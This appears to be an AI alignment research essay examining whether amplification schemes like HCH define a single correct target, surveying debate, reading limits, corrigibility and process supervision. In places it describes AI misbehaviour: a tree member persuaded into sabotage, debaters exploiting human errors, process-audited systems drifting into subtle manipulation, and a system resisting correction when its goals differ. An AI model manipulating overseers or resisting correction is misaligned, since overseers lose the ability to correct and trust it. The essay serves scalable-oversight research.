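In the comments on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it asked whether some of these solutions might be weird. For example, HCH could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, or it could be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Since any real system would only approximate HCH, cousin_it wondered whether the approximation would find the right solution. Christiano agreed that when chains don't end, specifying the person isn't enough to define HCH, and "there is a class of solutions". He wrote that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out.

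In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he had already described a similar case, a "virus" answer that makes its reader respond to every question with the virus. He thought it unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't answer those with a virus. He also hoped people could check their reasoning closely enough to remove errors faster than they introduced them. If they couldn't, he would allow only questions whose chains end.

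There are simple ways to make chains end. Vaniver, another commenter, suggested that Hugh could label each subquestion with the number of times it has been divided, or with the whole list of questions that led to it, so that copies further down could spot a loop. A stuck copy could report that it didn't know how to make progress.

The strictest version gives every question a budget. With a budget of 0, Hugh answers alone. With a budget of *n*, he can consult copies whose budget is *n* − 1, so *f*ₙ(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *f*ₙ₋₁). This gives exactly one answer for each budget, but the answer can change with the budget. If Hugh's unaided answer to the self-negating question is no, he answers yes with a budget of 1, no with a budget of 2, and keeps alternating as the budget grows. The two questions about the jobs can behave the same way. Hugh and his copies pass the question back and forth between the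 two wordings until the last copy has to answer alone, and that copy gets the original wording if the budget is even and the other wording if it is odd. If Hugh's gut reactions to "better" and "worse" don't match, his answer flips each time the tree gets one level deeper. A deeper tree therefore brings the answer closer to a target only if Hugh uses the extra levels to work on the question.

Nobody knows how much work a limited tree could do. When cousin_it asked about ten levels of people who each have one day and ten questions, Christiano thought they might manage to "go from no calculus to general relativity", though he said most people were less optimistic. That tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. But cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough for anyone in it to become fluent in calculus.

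A third commenter, Richard Kennaway, thought a tree with no loops would only give Hugh the answer he would have reached alone, but faster. He meant this as a criticism, but it is close to what the one-target view needs. If HCH amounted to Hugh thinking for a very long time, the way he split the question would affect only the speed. But unlike a person who thinks for years and remembers what they learned last month, a copy in the tree knows only what its question contains.

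### Reflective oracles and a person frozen in time

The researcher Abram Demski compared HCH with reflective oracles, which computer scientists use to study programs that reason about themselves. According to *Single bit reflective oracles are enough*, such an oracle answers whether a program with access to the same oracle produces an output that begins in a certain way with at least a given threshold probability. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold, which is how the self-negating question got a consistent answer.

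An unlimited reflective oracle is too powerful to model HCH, because it can give the result of any computation, however long. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains that even time limits can fail, because a program could give itself exponentially more time with each call to the oracle and eventually simulate any program. A limit on the whole chain of calls prevents this. Demski's version of HCH limits both each person's time and the size of the whole tree, and treats the person as a program with access to the oracle.

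This puts HCH on firmer mathematical ground, but Demski's main point was that HCH amplifies one person at one moment. A copy can consult others, but nobody in the tree can spend a year learning which ways of splitting questions work and then split them differently. Consulting HCH about HCH just gives HCH again, so the definition has no further step at which Hugh could improve.

Demski contrasted this with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves the longer it runs. A logical inductor provably gives its future probabilities more weight than its present ones. Demski knew of no comparable guarantee for HCH. That is a problem for the view that disagreements are mistakes that practice would remove, because the practice has to happen before anyone copies Hugh. Ten years of splitting questions may make Hugh wiser, but they would also make him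 a different *H*, with a different *f*.

### From one answer to the same answer

The proof of uniqueness assumes a particular *H*. Two people have two equations, *f*₁(*q*) = *H*₁(*q*, *f*₁) and *f*₂(*q*) = *H*₂(*q*, *f*₂). If every chain ends, each equation has one solution, but the proof doesn't show that the two solutions are the same. The two-part and three-part splits of the job question show that they can differ. Both trees end after one level, so each has exactly one answer, but one answer is A and the other is B.

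Different instructions can also make the same person a different *H*. The proof doesn't cover rewording either. Questions enter the equation as text, so "Is A better than B?" and "Is B worse than A?" are separate inputs, and *f* can give them incompatible answers and still satisfy the equation.

The one-target view is compatible with some disagreement. Christiano was defining *a* human's enlightened judgment, so two people with different values can have different targets without either being mistaken. But the view does require one person's answer to stay the same under reasonable changes to the split, the instructions and the wording. For factual questions, it also requires two capable people with the same evidence to reach about the same answer. Both requirements assume that reasoners converge once they are capable enough and have enough help.

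Any programming language above a low threshold can simulate any other, so the choice of language affects how long a calculation takes but not what it can calculate. Christiano hoped that human reasoning has a similar threshold. He wrote that a four-year-old with access to their own considered judgments would still play terrible chess, while an adult would probably play perfectly. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the answer. Two adults who started with different splits could both ask this, discover each other's methods, and switch to the better one.

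Chess is a favorable case, because the rules determine the right answer and one simple method finds it. For political economy, there may be no method that every capable adult would recognize as best. Hugh could ask the machine which method to use, but the result would still depend on him, because the machine's answer is his own considered judgment about methods. If he and a colleague have different ideas about what makes a method good, they may disagree about which one to use. Christiano accepted that there might be no threshold, in which case the child's failure would be a bad sign for adults. He added that this might still be all right, since people's considered judgment is probably much wiser than they are.

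Christiano's later work on universality tried to make the hope precise. A system is universal, roughly, if it is better informed than any computation simpler than itself. To define "better informed", he imagined an observer who hears what two systems expect. Suppose that one system predicts 7,000 passengers a day on a new bus route and the other predicts 4,000. If the observer would always go with the first system's estimate, whatever else they learned about the two sets of estimates, then the first system dominates the second. In symbols, with *E* for the observer's expectations, *E*₁ for the first system's, and Φ for what the observer learns about both systems' estimates, dominance means that

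*E*[*X* | Φ] = *E*[*E*₁[*X*] | Φ]

for every quantity *X* with a limited range.

If two amplified people dominated *each other* in this sense, their answers would have to agree. An observer who learned of the two passenger estimates would have to expect both 7,000 (because the first person dominates the second) and 4,000 (because the second dominates the first), so they could never think such a disagreement possible. The one-target view depends on this convergence. But universality only requires a system to dominate computations simpler than itself, so two large trees of the same size might disagree, with neither dominating the other, even if each dominates smaller trees.

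Another gap is that dominance depends on the observer. In Christiano's example, a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he thinks Alice knows everything he knows. Dominance also concerns estimates of quantities, such as the number of passengers, and it is unclear what it would mean to be better informed about how much passengers should count against cost.

Christiano also did not claim that HCH is universal. He expected people to behave badly if they could receive any input, however strange or complicated, so he wanted to restrict what each person sees. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot of material at once, and a strict limit would prevent them from using it. Ought's judges worked under a strict limit of a few hundred characters each.

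### A single ideal in recent work on oversight

The idea of one target persists in more recent plans, though usually without HCH. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to safety, which includes "amplified oversight". This aims to make a person's feedback on an AI system's output as good as if the person understood all the system's reasons for producing it and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". The phrase implies that there is a correct decision to find.

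This ideal isn't defined in terms of splitting questions, so people can pursue it with many methods. Shah and colleagues' main example is debate, in which two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. A lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly decide whether a few lines picked out by another AI system were a mistake. Shah and colleagues also list amplification and a close relative, recursive reward modelling, in which AI helpers trained on easier problems assist people with harder ones. They say the difficulty with recursive reward modelling is deciding which simpler problems to use. On the one-target view, a bad choice would make the feedback worse without changing what counts as good feedback.

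They treat human biases in the same way, as influences that lead people to decisions they would not endorse on deeper reflection. Raters may, for example, favor longer answers. Developers can try to avoid situations in which a bias is strong, or model how the bias affects people's choices and infer what they really think. The second option is hard because a rater who picks the longer answer may have been swayed by its length or may value the extra detail. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the rater would say after unlimited reflection, which nobody can observe.

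### Errors that repetition doesn't average away

The claim that repeated judgments remove disagreement is true of one kind of error. If each person independently has a 20 percent chance of getting a step wrong, a majority vote of five people is wrong only about 6 percent of the time. But if the step misleads 80 percent of people, the majority is wrong about 94 percent of the time, and more votes would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

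In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute models a person as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. Asking the same question repeatedly removes noise by revealing the most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, the only remedy is to ask different questions. Splitting the original question differently can therefore avoid an error, and disagreement between two splits can be useful evidence that one of them included a question whose most likely answer is wrong.

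To get a guarantee, Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In his version of debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob that it is false. Bob can change the human's answers however he likes on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. This is a demanding version of the one-target view, since it accepts a conclusion only if no small set of human mistakes could have produced it.

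The guarantee depends on which questions the fraction refers to. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they ordinarily meet, while trained debaters learn to ask questions that fall almost entirely within that 1 percent. Christiano described the same difficulty about a decade earlier in *Implementing our considered judgment*. He noted that a machine that correctly answers 99.999 percent of random questions can still be useless, because nearly all random strings of text are gibberish and it could fail on every question that makes sense. He proposed training the machine on the kinds of question that come up when answering others. In Irving's version, developers can observe which questions debaters ask, but they can't tell from this how often people get those questions wrong.

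A reader asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. One respondent said that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Another option was to raise ε until the method stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. The respondent conceded that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets the safety margin by how large ε can be while the method still makes progress, not by how often people are wrong.

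Some evidence suggests that systematic errors are common where oversight will matter most. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people checking a model they knew was usually but not always right. They also reanalysed data from earlier work with more optimistic results, and found that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

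Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, question the assumption, shared by amplification and debate, that one person can judge each small part clearly and correctly. They give the example of judging how relevant a particular experiment is to whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts can disagree about that, and splitting the question further may only produce more questions like it. They think splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in AI safety research.

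They also point out that errors in different parts can have a common cause. Suppose that ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, all ten will mislead in about one case in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, they will all mislead in one case in ten. Two teams could split the evidence differently, rely on the same assumption, and agree on the wrong answer. Agreement between splits is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the teams have found the target.

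All of this assumes that the questions have right answers. Questions about the weight of Mars or the contents of a film review clearly do, but for the choice between two transit systems, amplification was supposed to define the right answer. If Hugh would keep a bias through every level of the tree, then by that definition the bias is part of his enlightened judgment, not an error in it. A defender of the one-target view can reply that people would disown most of their biases if they thought about them for long enough, but this is a claim about human psychology and could be false. Otherwise the defender has to judge Hugh's answers by a standard other than HCH, and HCH then no longer defines the target and is only one way of trying to reach it.

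## The view that every choice of procedure defines a different target

Christiano's definition of HCH mentions a person and a question-answering machine, but it doesn't specify how long each copy of the person thinks, how much each may read or what instructions they follow. Nobody could work out an answer without these details. Suppose two sensible ways of specifying them lead to different answers. If an answer is right because HCH gives it, then neither answer is a mistake, and the two versions of HCH are different targets. A developer has to choose between them, and the idea of amplification gives no grounds for preferring one.

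In the comment on paulfchristiano's post, Rafael Harth writes the human and the thinking time as subscripts, HCH*ₕ,ₜ*. Later essays by Harth add a third subscript, ℓ, for the channel between copies, meaning the kind and length of messages they can send. A fuller list would also include the wording of questions, the instructions and the rule for combining answers.

Write θ for a complete list of settings. The proof of uniqueness covers only one θ at a time.

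### How each setting can change an answer

Changing the person changes the values in the tree as well as the skill. In the two-job example, job A wins only if pay gets more than 3/7 of the weight. Someone who has been in debt might give pay half the weight, and someone with small children might give it a quarter. Both could stand by their weighting however long they consulted copies of themselves. A developer who uses one judge for many users applies that judge's weighting to all of them.

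The time each copy has can affect which problems it can solve, as well as how polished its answers are. Harth suggests a rough model in which each answered subquestion adds a fixed fraction *c* to what a copy already understands, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. After *n* subquestions, the copy understands (1 + *c*)*ⁿ* times as much as at the start. If *c* is one tenth, 20 subquestions multiply understanding by about 7, and 100 multiply it by about 14,000. Real progress is much less smooth, but Harth concludes that for any fixed time limit *t* there is a level of difficulty at which a copy runs out of time even if every reply it gets is perfect. Beyond that level, copies with a day each may solve problems that copies with fifteen minutes can only guess at.

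Even "fifteen minutes each" doesn't specify whether the clock runs while a real person waits for replies. Ought discusses this in its list of possible designs, which mostly reviews Christiano's ideas. If the clock stops, the person gets extra time to think. Ought preferred to have a second person take over when the replies arrive, but that person loses anything the first noticed but didn't write down. The first person could also write a simple program in advance to combine the replies, but then couldn't react to them. For example, someone who had written "average the scores" for the two jobs couldn't notice afterwards that scoring both commute and hours counted daily life twice.

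Limiting how much each person reads can remove whole abilities. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano argues for strict limits and accepts that translation will get worse, since nobody in the tree will see a whole sentence. Someone who knows French well will recognize "il a cassé sa pipe" as an idiom for dying, but if they see only the last two words, they will write "his pipe". Christiano expects that after enough rounds, the tree's answers might show no knowledge of French and only recommend a dictionary.

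Choosing how to word a question includes choosing what to leave out. Ought's designs let a person replace part of a question with a pointer, a label such as "#1" that the next person can open or pass on unopened. Someone deciding whether the city should close "line #1" may just compare passenger numbers with costs, but if they open the pointer and read the line's name, they may remember that no other line stops at the hospital. Ought also suggests saving answers for reuse, and a saved answer from someone who never opened the pointer would apply to every line in the city. Psychologists have measured how much wording sways people, but a designer has to choose some wording even if the effect is small.

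Ought intended people to return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked, but an instruction to answer exactly the question given would be just as natural. Under that instruction, the reply to "Is the first design cheaper?" might be "yes", while a person trying to be helpful would add that the estimate leaves out a bridge. The person one level up could easily reach a different verdict after reading the longer reply.

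The combining rule alone can reverse a verdict, as it did with the two jobs. Someone also has to decide when to stop combining. In one of Ought's designs, every answer starts as "I don't know", and people keep improving parts of the tree, with each change spreading to the parts that depend on it. A developer who stops after a month gets the current answer, which the order of work may affect, although Ought thought the order might not matter if all that counts is reaching good answers eventually.

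Six settings with two sensible values each make 64 procedures. A developer can commit to one before seeing any answers without choosing the answers, just as a country can require unanimous juries without choosing the verdicts. But if the developer runs all 64 and keeps the one with the most convenient answer, the developer has chosen that answer, at least on questions where the procedures disagree.

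### The worker, the table and the manual

William Saunders of Ought thought people often pictured the human in HCH in a misleading way. He described three possibilities, which differ in who decides how to split a question.

In the Mechanical Turk picture, named after Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the human is a hired worker called Bob. Bob gets a question of reasonable length, thinks about it briefly, sends subquestions to other workers and turns their replies into an answer. The case for trusting the system is that Bob means well, thinks with ordinary human concepts, and writes in plain language that other people can monitor. The reasoning of the whole tree of workers should therefore stay close to the way people reason.

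The lookup-table picture replaces Bob with a table written by a safety research team led by Alice. The team lists 100 million possible questions that it says cover all human reasoning. For each question, it also writes the subquestions to ask and simple code to combine the replies. The "human" in HCH is a program that finds the right row. The case for trusting this system depends on what Alice's team knows about safety, what it can prove about the table, and how well the table performs in trials.

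The overseer's manual combines the two. Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions safely, and Bob studies and follows it while the team checks his work. The team has run many experiments with people like Bob, so it knows roughly what he will do. It uses Bob only because the table would be too big to write. Saunders compares this to translation. Nobody could write down the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but a school can train a person to translate any of them.

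Saunders considered the Mechanical Turk picture incomplete. Well-meaning workers who each see one question might hand control to some unsafe process, by accident or on purpose, and he found it hard to trust them to keep avoiding this as the tree grew. He thought the design work by Alice's team might prevent it.

His argument supports the view that amplification has many targets, although he was writing about safety and did not argue for that view, because it places the important decisions with Alice instead of Bob. One row of the table has to specify how to compare two jobs, and the way it splits daily life can determine which job is preferred. The full table contains 100 million such decisions, and a second team with equally good intentions would make many of them differently.

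Definitions are among those decisions. One reader worried that errors would build up as in a game of telephone, because each worker understands words a little differently. Saunders replied that the manual could give definitions and examples, and that the people writing the table could coordinate on meanings. This would make the tree more consistent, but Alice's team would then decide what "safe", "fair" or "better" means for everyone who uses it.

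### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai pointed out a drawback of the table and the manual. People had liked Christiano's approach partly because a system would learn to reason as humans do, including in situations nobody had planned for. The alternative was for researchers to find and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building anything, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on "highly reliable agent design". Dai asked whether we are back to relying on researchers to do that if the human is a table, or a person who mostly applies one.

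Saunders agreed "to some extent". A table would need some way to resolve every mistake, which could take a lot of resources. With a manual, Bob could still use some judgment. He would understand a question with a typo, for example, though tight reading limits would leave him few chances to notice anything else. Saunders also expected the table to be far larger than a compact theory of reasoning, so the team could make it more robust by adding rows, such as a copy of every question with harmless typos or a thousand questions that check whether something has gone wrong. He concluded that the problem might be easier than the one Dai described but would still be tricky.

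Adding rows for typos creates invariance to rewording by hand, and it works only as far as the team can tell which changes are harmless. A misspelling is obviously harmless, but the team would have to decide whether "Which job is better?" and "Which job should I take?" mean the same thing.

Another reader was more critical, saying that the table and the manual sounded like the AI of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote the rules themselves. To this reader, HCH therefore did not seem to fully explain how to make a good target. Saunders answered that HCH might still make such a system easier to specify, but he accepted that appealing to human reasoning was not enough.

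### Why tight reading limits give the manual more power

The reason for a manual is a security problem. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating with the rest of the tree, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Adding copies of the person doesn't help, because the same argument would persuade all of them. So he wants to break large questions into pieces so simple that people can test them for attacks beforehand.

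Christiano estimated that one person trying a new question every 30 seconds during working hours would get through about 200,000 a year, and ten people would get through two million. He thought a more targeted search could feasibly test the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He felt fairly safe relying on a set of that size, but unsafe with one of 10³⁰. Saunders calculated that these sizes correspond to roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. Ought's film-review judges could see up to 400 characters, or around 70 words, so even their limit allowed more text than the 38 words that correspond to Christiano's unsafe size.

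When the set of possible inputs is this small, a developer could in principle record what the person does with each one and replace the person with a table of those responses. As Saunders observed, anyone who doubts that a table could do some task should also doubt that people working under such limits could do it. The limits also exclude knowledge that people have but can't put into words. To show that a tree could still recognize pictures, Christiano described a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends the claim about the ears with a claim about two lines that meet at an angle, and so on down to a single pixel that the judge may look at. People don't recognize cats this way, so somebody has to think up the chain of claims. Saunders said that people would first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI system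 would then learn from that reasoning.

Christiano acknowledged that harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result, as when a tree works out a user's values and then optimizes for them. Besides "being sensible", the human therefore needs a theory of which splits are dangerous, and Christiano expected further research to provide it. He thought that if amplification works well, it is about equally likely to rest on a small core of explicit reasoning that researchers understand or on a messy core learned from people. He expected the explicit core to contain a method for answering deep questions, not the answers themselves. This weakens Dai's objection somewhat, because Alice's team would not have to solve everything in advance, but the team would still have to decide what counts as a good method.

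### Many ways to become your ideal self

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith found a similar problem in the theory of value. He examined the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, you would value it after some process of idealization. The process might include learning all the relevant facts, shedding your biases or having many copies of you debate the matter. HCH is a process of this kind. One attraction of the view is that it allows for people being wrong about their values. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew.

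Correcting a factual mistake is the easy case. Carlsmith also imagines a harder one, in which a novel turns most of its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on them, and it's unclear whether their idealization should include reading it. They would call the book brainwashing now, but after reading it they would say it had opened their eyes. If the right values are whatever the process produces, we can't use them to decide whether the book belongs in it.

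Including all the information doesn't solve the problem, because the order may matter. Someone who reads the novel and then spends a year nursing a sick parent might end up with different values from someone who does these things in the reverse order, even though both have the same information. Information also doesn't determine how to resolve conflicts, such as one between a simple principle and a strong intuition about a particular case. And a mind that could hold all the facts would be so unlike ours that its values might seem alien. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favorite world is full of tiny mirrored machines running a computation that isn't conscious and that he can't understand. This larger mind insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may see something precious that Carlsmith can't, or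 its values may have gone wrong, and it is hard to see what fact would settle which.

Carlsmith allows that different idealizations might largely agree, but he argues that if they don't, there may be no further fact that makes one of them the true one. In HCH, the corresponding choices are what the copies read, the order in which they ask their questions, and the manual's instructions for weighing the replies.

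### Where there is something to score against

This argument does not carry over neatly to factual questions, as the effect of order shows. Under the ordinary rules of probability, two people who start with the same opinions and learn the same two pieces of evidence should end up with the same probability, whichever piece they learned first. If two copies of Hugh read the same engineering reports in opposite orders and disagree about whether a bridge will hold, at least one of them has made a mistake by a standard that doesn't depend on either copy. No comparable rule requires the novel and the year of nursing to have the same effect in either order.

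John Rawls distinguished procedures that aim at an independent right result from procedures that determine what the right result is. When people share a cake, equal slices are the fair result, and letting whoever cuts the cake take the last slice guarantees them. A criminal trial also has a right result, convicting the guilty and only the guilty, but no trial is certain to reach it. A series of fair bets among willing players has no independent right result. Whatever distribution of money the players end up with is fair because it came from fair bets.

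Ought's film-review study scored each setting against the same known right answers about the films. For questions like these, there is one target, and some procedures are better than others at reaching it, so the claim that each procedure defines its own target is wrong.

But amplification is meant for questions that nobody can check, and many of those are factual too. Developers could score procedures on similar questions with known answers and hope that the scores carry over. Suppose two procedures each get 95 percent of the checkable yes-or-no questions right. They can disagree on at most 10 percent of those questions, but the scores don't limit how often they disagree on the rest. The uncheckable factual questions still have only one target, but nobody can see which procedure is closer to it.

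Factual questions can also hide choices about meaning. "How many people would use each route?" has an answer only after someone decides whether a person who rides twice a year counts. In 1982, Saul Kripke raised a problem for the natural approach of asking what the person who posed the question would say after enough thought. There are many ways to idealize a speaker, and he argued that we can favor one only by assuming we already know what the speaker means.

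Questions of value and advice may be more like the bets. If so, it is hard to see why anyone would want a bigger or more careful tree. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) explains how the philosopher David Enoch made this point against theories of idealized desire. You replace the battery in your watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and a new battery would be pointless. Likewise, if HCH's answer is right only because HCH gives it, an answer from two copies working for ten minutes seems to be as right, by its own definition, as one from a million copies.

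Sobel replies that better information can matter even without an independent right answer. To find out which ice cream you like best, a careful tester would have you clear your palate between flavors, make sure you were equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case you had just brushed your teeth. These steps help because they let you react to what each ice cream really tastes like, and the tester needn't have any idea which flavor ought to win. Similarly, a tree produces better advice about a job when it uses information about what the commute is like at eight in the morning than when it uses a guess.

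This is a good reason to reject procedures that mislead people about their options, and it shrinks the family of targets considerably, but not to one. Two procedures can describe both jobs with perfect accuracy and still lead people to different judgments about how much pay should count. Also, nobody can live through two careers in both orders and compare them, the way an ice cream tester can try the flavors in every order and look for a pattern.

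### Asking the tree which procedure to use

A defender of the one-target view can reply that the person should choose the procedure too, with the full help of amplification. The person would start with some procedure θ₀, use it to judge which procedure is best, and switch to that one, θ₁. They would then repeat the process with θ₁, and so on, until the answer is the procedure already in use. The choice would then reflect the person's own considered judgment instead of the tastes of Alice's team.

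But θ₀ is also a procedure that somebody has to choose. The result may depend on that choice, since more than one procedure can be judged best by the people who follow it. Suppose the rule in one manual is to keep lists of considerations short, because long lists count things twice. The rule in another is to divide every consideration as finely as possible, because broad headings hide things. People who follow either manual could well judge it to be the better one, for the reason it gives. But when they choose between the two jobs, the first manual leads them to A and the second to B.

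Carlsmith thinks passing such a test is too easy to mean much, because someone who had been successfully brainwashed would also approve of the brainwashing. He compares the circularity to a group that can't agree on a voting rule and decides to choose one by voting under the best rule.

The person could break the circle by starting from the methods they trust now, but Carlsmith sees several difficulties with this. People are often torn about methods, just as they are about jobs. Some would choose a method that locks in a false belief on the first day. It is also unclear why someone's preferences about methods should overrule everything else they care about. If a method they trust implies that they should give up something they cherish, they might reasonably start to doubt the method.

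Adding more checking doesn't give the process a natural stopping point either. If ten copies who think for a thousand years should approve each step, one can always ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, a million years, or another group to check the checkers. HCH avoids part of this problem by making the tree infinite, but an infinite tree still needs a time limit for each copy, a reading limit and a manual.

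The regress would be harmless if most sensible starting points led to the same procedure. It is reasonable to hope for this on factual questions, since people can test a procedure on questions with known answers and drop it if it keeps failing. On questions of value, such convergence would be a discovery about human psychology, and the definition of HCH doesn't guarantee it. Carlsmith thinks that even if the starting points did converge, a person would not have to accept the result. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to.

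Lukas Gloor, in a reply to Carlsmith, added that people have different amounts at stake in such a process. Someone with few settled values has little to lose by deferring to it, but someone with firm convictions might give up something they consider worth fighting for in exchange for a result that depends partly on how somebody happened to set up the process.

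## The view that helpfulness needs no unique target

Two good accountants may prepare different tax returns for the same client. One claims every deduction the rules allow, and the other leaves out those likely to prompt an audit. The client could reasonably be happy with either return, and "a good tax return" still has a meaning. Helpfulness may work the same way. Someone who holds this view can agree that the answer depends on the procedure, and even that no further fact makes one procedure the correct one. They think this is harmless as long as the user could accept every answer that a sensible procedure might give.

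### Nothing unacceptable in the set

Write *R* for the set of reasonable procedures and *f*_θ(*q*) for the answer that procedure θ gives to question *q*. The answers that reasonable procedures return form the set

*S*(*q*) = {*f*_θ(*q*) : θ in *R*}.

Agreement across procedures means that *S*(*q*) has exactly one member, whereas this view requires only that every member be acceptable. Neither condition implies the other. Reasonable procedures might give different answers about the two transit systems when either would serve the city well. They might also all have the same bias and return the same terrible answer.

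For plain questions of fact, this view gives almost the same results as the one-target view, because such questions have only one acceptable answer. It is more useful for advice, plans and designs, which can have several.

The condition would be empty if people could call a procedure unreasonable whenever they disliked its answer. They have to decide which procedures belong in *R* before anyone sees the answers, based on the procedures themselves, such as whether a procedure misinforms the judges. "Unacceptable" also can't mean "worse than the best answer", because then only the best answer would be acceptable.

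Drawing the line also takes judgment, so procedures could disagree about it too. But people find it much easier to recognize a terrible answer than to rank several good ones. Christiano relied on this in *Act based agents*, an essay on the website Arbital about AI systems that serve their users' short-term preferences. He argued that such a system needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. Similarly, two procedures that weigh pay differently would both reject a job that would ruin the user's health. They might still disagree about a job with a ninety-minute commute, so the view is most secure when all the answers are far from the line.

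### Correction in place of precision

The standard so far requires the system to avoid every unacceptable answer on its first attempt. Christiano gave a reason to relax this requirement in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does, clarify their preferences and remain in control.

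A system that simply pursues a slightly wrong model of what its user wants will keep the error and pass it on to any new system it helps to build. A corrigible system could start with the same error, but it would help to correct it, because its model would also include the user's wish to have the model improved. Christiano concludes that "an entire neighborhood of possible preferences" leads to the same outcome, so developers only have to start somewhere in that neighborhood.

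He admits that this is a simplification, since some small changes would still take a system out of the valley. The argument also fails for a system that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with the user. If its goals differ even slightly from the user's, the system has a reason to resist correction.

Christiano applied the argument to amplification, where the tree's values may drift from those of the person it started with as it grows. He had earlier hoped to show that each round keeps the tree "benign", meaning that it acts according to people's preferences, but he came to think he should have argued for corrigibility instead. A corrigible tree would keep trying to correct its own drift, unless the drift became large enough to destroy the corrigibility. On this account, two developers could write different manuals, start with different targets, and still both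 serve their users well.

The two job offers show what this requires. Say that one assistant starts by giving pay half of the weight and another gives it a third, while the user would settle on 42 percent. If each round of feedback closes half of the gap, both assistants approach 42 percent and recommend job B, because A needs about 43. But now let the user also move a tenth of the gap towards the assistant in each round. If the assistant starts at weight *w*₀, the two of them settle on

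(0.1 × *w*₀ + 0.5 × 0.42) / 0.6.

With the first assistant, the user ends up at 43.3 percent and takes job A. With the second, the same user ends up at 40.6 percent and takes job B. The user is content either way and cannot tell that the other assistant would have left them equally content with the other job.

Wei Dai raised a more general form of this problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), which is that the user may need correcting too. People may avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, prefer advisers who agree with them, or be careless about new experiences that powerful AI makes possible. A corrigible system would faithfully serve a user with these flaws, so concluding that the result is safe requires assuming that people's values would also correct themselves from a poor start. If they would, Dai points out, methods that try to learn human values directly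 would benefit as well, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

One reader replied that people's values may well correct themselves if people are careful, for example by building systems that keep checking their reasoning against the best current account of what counts as a mistake. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He put the number of people working full-time on such questions at three and called that a generous overestimate.

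### Endorsing the steps

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) offers another way to judge a system without a unique correct answer. Developers can supervise the system's process by giving each part a job that people understand and judging how well it does that job. Training on outcomes instead adjusts all the parts together to get the best final score. Astronomers similarly expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan for deploying it, although they had never watched a similar telescope unfold.

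Ought's main example is finding out whether iron supplements would help you. You first decide which supplement and which benefits you mean, then search for studies. You keep the randomized trials that address your question in people like you and have a tolerable risk of bias. If any remain, you combine them. If none do, you relax the question and search again. Two careful people could set different limits on bias and reach different conclusions, but they could find the step where they disagreed and discuss it.

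People can scrutinize the split in the same way, because choosing one is, as Ought puts it, "another subtask". To endorse a split, someone only has to examine the reasons for it and check for gaps and double counting, not prove that it is the only correct one. Training on outcomes would be much riskier, because a system trained to split questions in whatever way earned the highest ratings would learn splits that lead to the answers raters like.

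There is some evidence that supervising steps works. OpenAI reported in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that a reward model trained on feedback about individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but said it was unknown how far this would extend beyond mathematics. Mathematics is a favorable case because valid steps from the same premises can't lead to contradictory answers unless the premises already conflict, whereas sensible steps in choosing between two jobs can lead to either one.

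Steps that people endorse can also lead to an unacceptable answer, as when Ought's film-review judges overlooked gaps in arguments for false claims. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes further problems in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), which discusses a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky. If people audit a system's proposed steps, training rewards steps that look good to the auditor, and Byrnes expects the accompanying explanations to gradually become subtle manipulation. Some steps also make sense only in light of everything before them, so the auditor might have to redo most of the project to judge one.

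It is also unclear whether developers would keep supervising steps. Ought concedes that they can almost always improve a single measured score by training all the parts together, but the parts then lose their clear roles. It compares the two approaches to valleys that development can settle into, and describes the one around process-based systems as much narrower than the one around systems trained on outcomes.

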